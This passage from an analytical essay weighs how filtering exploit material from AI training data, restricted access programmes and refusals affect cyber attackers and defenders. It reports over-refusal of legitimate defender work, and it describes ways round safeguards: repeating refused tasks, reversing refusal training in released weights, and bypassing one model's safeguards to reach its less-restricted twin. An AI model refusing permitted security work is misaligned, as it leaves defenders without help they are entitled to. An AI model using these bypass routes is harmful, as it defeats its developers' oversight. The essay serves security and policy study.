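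K3.1 Pro's size would itself hinder an attacker. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active for each token, so fine-tuning it takes far more hardware than fine-tuning the Qwen3 models, the largest of which had 32 billion. This obstacle would be the same if Moonshot had removed no cyber data.

Moonshot could measure what the removal adds by fine-tuning both versions on the same attack material and comparing how much of it each needs to reach a given score. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they have only the released version. The experiment would also need a harder test, because the unfiltered version already solves all but about two of Moonshot's tasks.

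## Choosing what a filter keeps, removes or restricts

No published experiment seems to have removed only the exploit code from a large model's training data and then tested what the model could rebuild. A developer designing a filter therefore has to base the design on indirect evidence about what each kind of document contributes, and on who will be able to use the finished model.

### Six documents about one bug

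Suppose the maintainers of the picture program with the unchecked caption length fixed the bug in 2024, well before the model's training data ended. The training data could then include six kinds of public document about the bug.

| Document | Use in recognising the attack | Exploit stage it helps | Could a user supply it later? | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE description | Links a product to a kind of flaw | Locating | Yes, from the public catalogue | The model can't match software to known flaws from memory |
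| Patch diff | Shows the missing check, which other programs may also lack | Locating and some triggering | Yes, for open-source software | Fewer examples of secure repairs |
| Root-cause analysis | Explains which files are dangerous and why | Locating and triggering | Yes, if someone has published one | Less understanding of variations on the attack |
| Detection rule | Describes a bad file in terms a scanner can check | Triggering | Often, though security firms keep some rules private | Less practice at writing and correcting rules |
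| Crash input | Tests whether a scanner or patch works | Triggering | Yes, if it is public, and an agent may be able to make one | Fewer examples of how to test a fix |
| Full exploit | Shows what an attacker does after the crash | Weaponising | Yes, if it is public | Less help with exploits found on a victim's machine |

There is a fairly strong case for keeping the CVE description, the patch and the root-cause analysis. Defenders use all three, and an attacker can paste them into a prompt anyway. The detection rule is also worth keeping, but a filter that searches for attack code might delete it by mistake, because a rule has to contain the pattern it looks for. A rule that compares the caption's stated length with its real length reveals little more than the patch does. A rule written for one particular exploit may quote part of that exploit, in which case a developer could cut just the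 quotation.

Whether to remove crash inputs is harder to decide. Removing them would barely hinder a strong agent, since Mythos Preview triggered about four-fifths of the Firefox and Windows flaws without one, but it would hinder a weaker model more. Defenders also need crash inputs to check their patches and scanners, and many are in the test files of ordinary software projects. A reasonable compromise is to keep those test files and remove collections of crash inputs that exist only to demonstrate attacks.

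Of the six, the full exploit is the best candidate for removal because it is the only one that contains much about weaponising, including methods an attacker could reuse on other programs.

A writeup can explain in words the same exploit methods that code carries out. A filter that removes code and keeps prose would keep a clear explanation of how to get around address randomisation, but delete a file that only crashes a picture viewer. Sorting passages by the exploit stage they help with would probably be better. The filter would then remove detailed instructions for weaponising a vulnerability, whether in code or prose, and keep explanations of causes, symptoms and fixes.

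This requires a more precise filter than one that detects code. Rathi and Radford's token filtering is more precise, but they tested it only on medicine. It may be harder to distinguish an explanation of how to evade a defence from a warning that attackers evade it, since the two can use almost the same words.

### Bugs disclosed after training

Now suppose that another company's picture viewer has the same mistake, and the company discloses it a month after the model's training data ended. No filter could have removed documents that didn't exist yet, and a user can paste the new advisory into the prompt.

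The model may still know a lot that applies to the new bug, because the new viewer runs on the same operating system with the same defences. From old writeups, it could have learned that a length supplied by an outsider shouldn't be trusted, what kinds of damage a false length can do, and how attackers have turned such damage into control.

The details of an exploit become less useful as people install the patch, but its techniques stay useful until the system's defences change. The age of a document is therefore a poor guide to whether a filter should remove it. A ten-year-old writeup about a program nobody uses any more could teach a model more about turning a vulnerability into a working exploit than an advisory from last month.

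### What defenders would lose

The closest available measurement of how much filtering harms defenders comes from an experiment that added security text to a model's training. *XekRung Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's security laboratory, describes training Qwen3-8B on five billion more tokens of security text, followed by worked examples and reinforcement learning. The model's average score on 15 security tests rose from 72.0% to 81.0%, which means about a third fewer wrong answers. Its average on general tests fell by less than one point.

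The tests cover threat intelligence, vulnerability analysis, general security knowledge and professional certification, so they are closer to defensive work than ExploitBench is. If removing security text had the opposite effect from adding it, a small model would lose a noticeable but not severe amount of defensive skill. However, the original Qwen3-8B had presumably already been trained on plenty of security text, and a model trained on none could score much lower than 72%.

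The size and quality of the underlying model also mattered. Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model almost nine times as large as Qwen3-8B, scored 77.6% without Alibaba's extra training. Three other specialist security models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 62.9% and 68.5%, below the ordinary Qwen3-8B. A developer might therefore filter some security text out of a large model's training data and still help defenders more than a small specialist model would.

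Alibaba's results can't show how much removing only the exploits would reduce the model's performance. The training text mixed PoC exploits with technical writeups, detection rules, patches, system logs and the company's internal documents, and the researchers report one score for the finished model. They also doubt that supplying documents in the prompt can fully replace training, because security work requires reasoning about how parts of a system interact. If they are right, neither a defender nor an attacker could fully make up for filtered training text by pasting it into the prompt.

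Some of this knowledge also makes a model's refusals more useful. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks GPT-5.5 for an exploit for React2Shell, the website flaw from December 2025. The model declines but offers a tool that checks for vulnerable versions, rules for searching logs, and detection rules. A model trained without security text could also decline, but it would have trouble offering those alternatives.

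### Four policies

The choice of filter depends on how capable the model is and whether its developer plans to publish the weights. The developer can also combine these four policies.

| Policy | Likely effect on attackers | Main cost to defenders | Most plausible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only operational material | Less copying of known exploits, but a strong model may rebuild them | Less help with captured exploits | Small open-weight models for security work |
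| Remove all security text | Less specialised knowledge, if filtering starts early in training | Poor understanding of advisories, rules and perhaps secure coding | Small general-purpose models, open-weight or hosted |
| Remove security tasks from reinforcement learning | Less practice at attacking, with the knowledge left in place | Less practice at finding and confirming flaws | Large open-weight models |
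| Keep everything and restrict access | Little help for most users, full help for approved ones | Refusals and paperwork | Frontier models on the developer's own servers |

Removing only operational material makes the most sense for a small model, which is less able to write the missing code itself. Even larger models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 exploited only 8% of the web flaws in Zhao and colleagues' study from the description alone. A small model trained on the remaining prose could still explain an advisory or draft a detection rule. The main weakness is that small models are also the cheapest to fine-tune, so the filter would mostly stop people who use the model without fine-tuning it. For a frontier model, this policy would probably accomplish little by itself.

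Removing all security text could suit a model that summarises documents or answers customers' questions, because its users would hardly miss it. It is a poor choice for a programming model, because advice about checking the length of a caption is also security text, and a model that has never read such advice may write more programs that omit the check. For a frontier model, the developer would have to retrain from scratch, and general programming skill might still make up for some of the missing security knowledge.

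Security tasks are easier to remove than pretraining text because reinforcement learning comes late in training. The developer can keep a finished base model and doesn't have to classify billions of documents. The developer could also drop only the tasks that reward a working exploit and keep those that reward a correct patch. The evidence that removing tasks helps is weak, though, because Moonshot removed tasks and text together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Even without security tasks, ordinary debugging tasks would teach a model to test its work and try again.

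Restricting access works only while the developer controls the model. Refusal training stays in a published model, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals without reversing the training, by repeating the refused tasks a few times.

A licence is no substitute for a filter. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes commercial obligations that Moonshot placed on companies selling access to K3. Such terms can influence a cloud provider, but they have little effect on a criminal running a private copy.

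### How developers restrict access

In April 2026, Anthropic let only about 40 organisations use Mythos Preview, while OpenAI tried to reach many more defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, unlocks more capabilities for users who pass stricter identity checks. Its highest tier then offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. In OpenAI's React2Shell example, GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes a vulnerable test server and an exploit for it.

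By August, OpenAI had another programme, Daybreak, with two levels of access. Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual system-level guardrails. The Next Web lists its intended uses as finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Even without those guardrails, Sol refuses some requests, such as testing the defences of a live system. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less often and perform some security tasks better. Vetted users can access it through Daybreak Red.

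eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that the model completed 95% of the advanced security requests in OpenAI's internal test, including requests to develop chains of exploits and bypass logins. The article also mentions identity checks, monitoring and additional account controls. The 95% figure shows that approved users seldom meet a refusal. The test didn't measure how well the vetting keeps attackers out or how often they gain access to an approved user's account, and the case for restricted access depends on both.

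Much of the burden falls on defenders outside these programmes. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them had been getting high refusal rates from the leading models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. The rate could be much higher for security staff. If only 2% of sessions involved security work, for example, the safeguards could interrupt every one of them and the overall rate could still be below 5%.

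Anthropic launched Mythos 5, the same model as Fable with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. By November it had expanded the programme through which other organisations can apply. Using one model for both avoids the cost of training two, but anyone who bypasses Fable's safeguards has access to Mythos's full capabilities. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for trusted users. An attacker who bypassed the public model's safeguards would then gain less, but the developer would have to maintain two models, and the public one would be worse at security work that nobody objects to.

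### Teaching models to attack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders need models with more offensive skill because AI agents change the economics of crime. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets or used the same simple attack on everyone. An agent can tailor attacks to thousands of neglected systems and make a profit even if most of the attacks fail. If, hypothetically, each attempt costs $1 and one in a thousand brings in $5,000, the attacker makes an average profit of $4 per attempt.

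They expect filtering to fail against such attackers for several reasons. Many attacks need only general reasoning and programming skill, not a memorised exploit. Agents can look up new information while they work. An attacker needs only an occasional success, so a filter has to catch nearly everything. Attackers can also use open-weight models or train their own, whatever other developers do.

The point about looking things up is well supported, but the claim about general reasoning is less secure. Zhuo and colleagues cite the 2024 experiment with teams of GPT-4 agents, but nobody had filtered attack material out of GPT-4's training data, and the agents also had documents about each type of attack. The experiment shows that agents don't need a description of the particular flaw, but it doesn't show whether they need to have learned about attacks.

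Zhuo and colleagues propose tests that cover whole attacks, and agents that learn from practice instead of following steps set by an expert. They would keep these agents in cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems, and log everything the agents do. Developers would measure each version's offensive skill before deciding where it could run. The attacking agents' discoveries would then help train defensive agents that only detect, explain and repair flaws. Developers could release the defensive agents more widely.

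Developers could do this and still filter the models they release. A company could keep an unfiltered attacking model in a cyber range and publish a filtered model that writes patches. The Firefox and Windows results suggest this division is feasible, because a model that cannot weaponise a flaw can still trigger it, and so check a repair. The separation would be incomplete, because the planned outputs include regression tests, and one for the picture program would probably contain a file that crashes the old version.

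Zhuo and colleagues also discuss reasons for doubt. Good data on complex attacks is hard to get, existing agents use specialist security tools poorly, and attackers may avoid software that fails unpredictably. They respond to the last point that criminals have often adopted unreliable tools once these lowered costs. They acknowledge that limiting expert-level attack skill to responsible users would be a significant challenge. The proposal depends heavily on the security of the ranges, because a leak would give attackers the model meant to prepare defenders for them.

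### Gradual release and the value of delay

Moonshot argues that publishing capable models helps more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, AsiaOne reports. A small company may not qualify for a restricted programme, or may be unable to send its code to an outside server. According to Maier, Moonshot also argues that cyber capability should spread gradually, which is its reason for keeping each open-weight release behind the best closed models.

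The argument has some force, since defenders are in a bad position if attackers get a strong model first. But comparing the skill of open and closed models leaves out who can use them. Mythos 5 was at first available to a small group of defenders, while anyone can download K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable on its simulated networks. An open-weight release can therefore stay behind the frontier and still give most people, including most attackers, more offensive skill than they had before. Moonshot's principle also sets no fixed limit, because the permitted level rises whenever a closed developer releases a stronger model.

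Governments may also set limits. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne. If the final rules treated publishing a model's weights as exporting it, Chinese developers might have to filter more thoroughly or keep some models private.

The best argument for an imperfect filter is that it delays attackers. AISI calls the gap of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the closed models can find and fix flaws. A filter could lengthen that period, but perhaps not by much. Between July and October, Moonshot's score on its own exploit test rose by 57 points without cyber data being removed. Removing the data lowered the score by about ten points, which equals about two weeks of progress at that pace.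 This estimate is crude because progress isn't steady and the ten points could be partly chance. A filter applied from the start of pre-training might delay attackers for longer.

A filter can also make attacks more expensive by requiring more attempts or more fine-tuning. How much that matters depends on the starting price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a filter made DeepSeek's model ten times as expensive to use on these tasks, it would still cost less than a quarter as much as Opus 4.5.

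The cost of fine-tuning deters attackers only if each of them has to pay it. One group can restore the missing skill to an open-weight model and publish the result for everyone else to download. The developer of a hosted model can at least close an account and change the safeguards after an attack.
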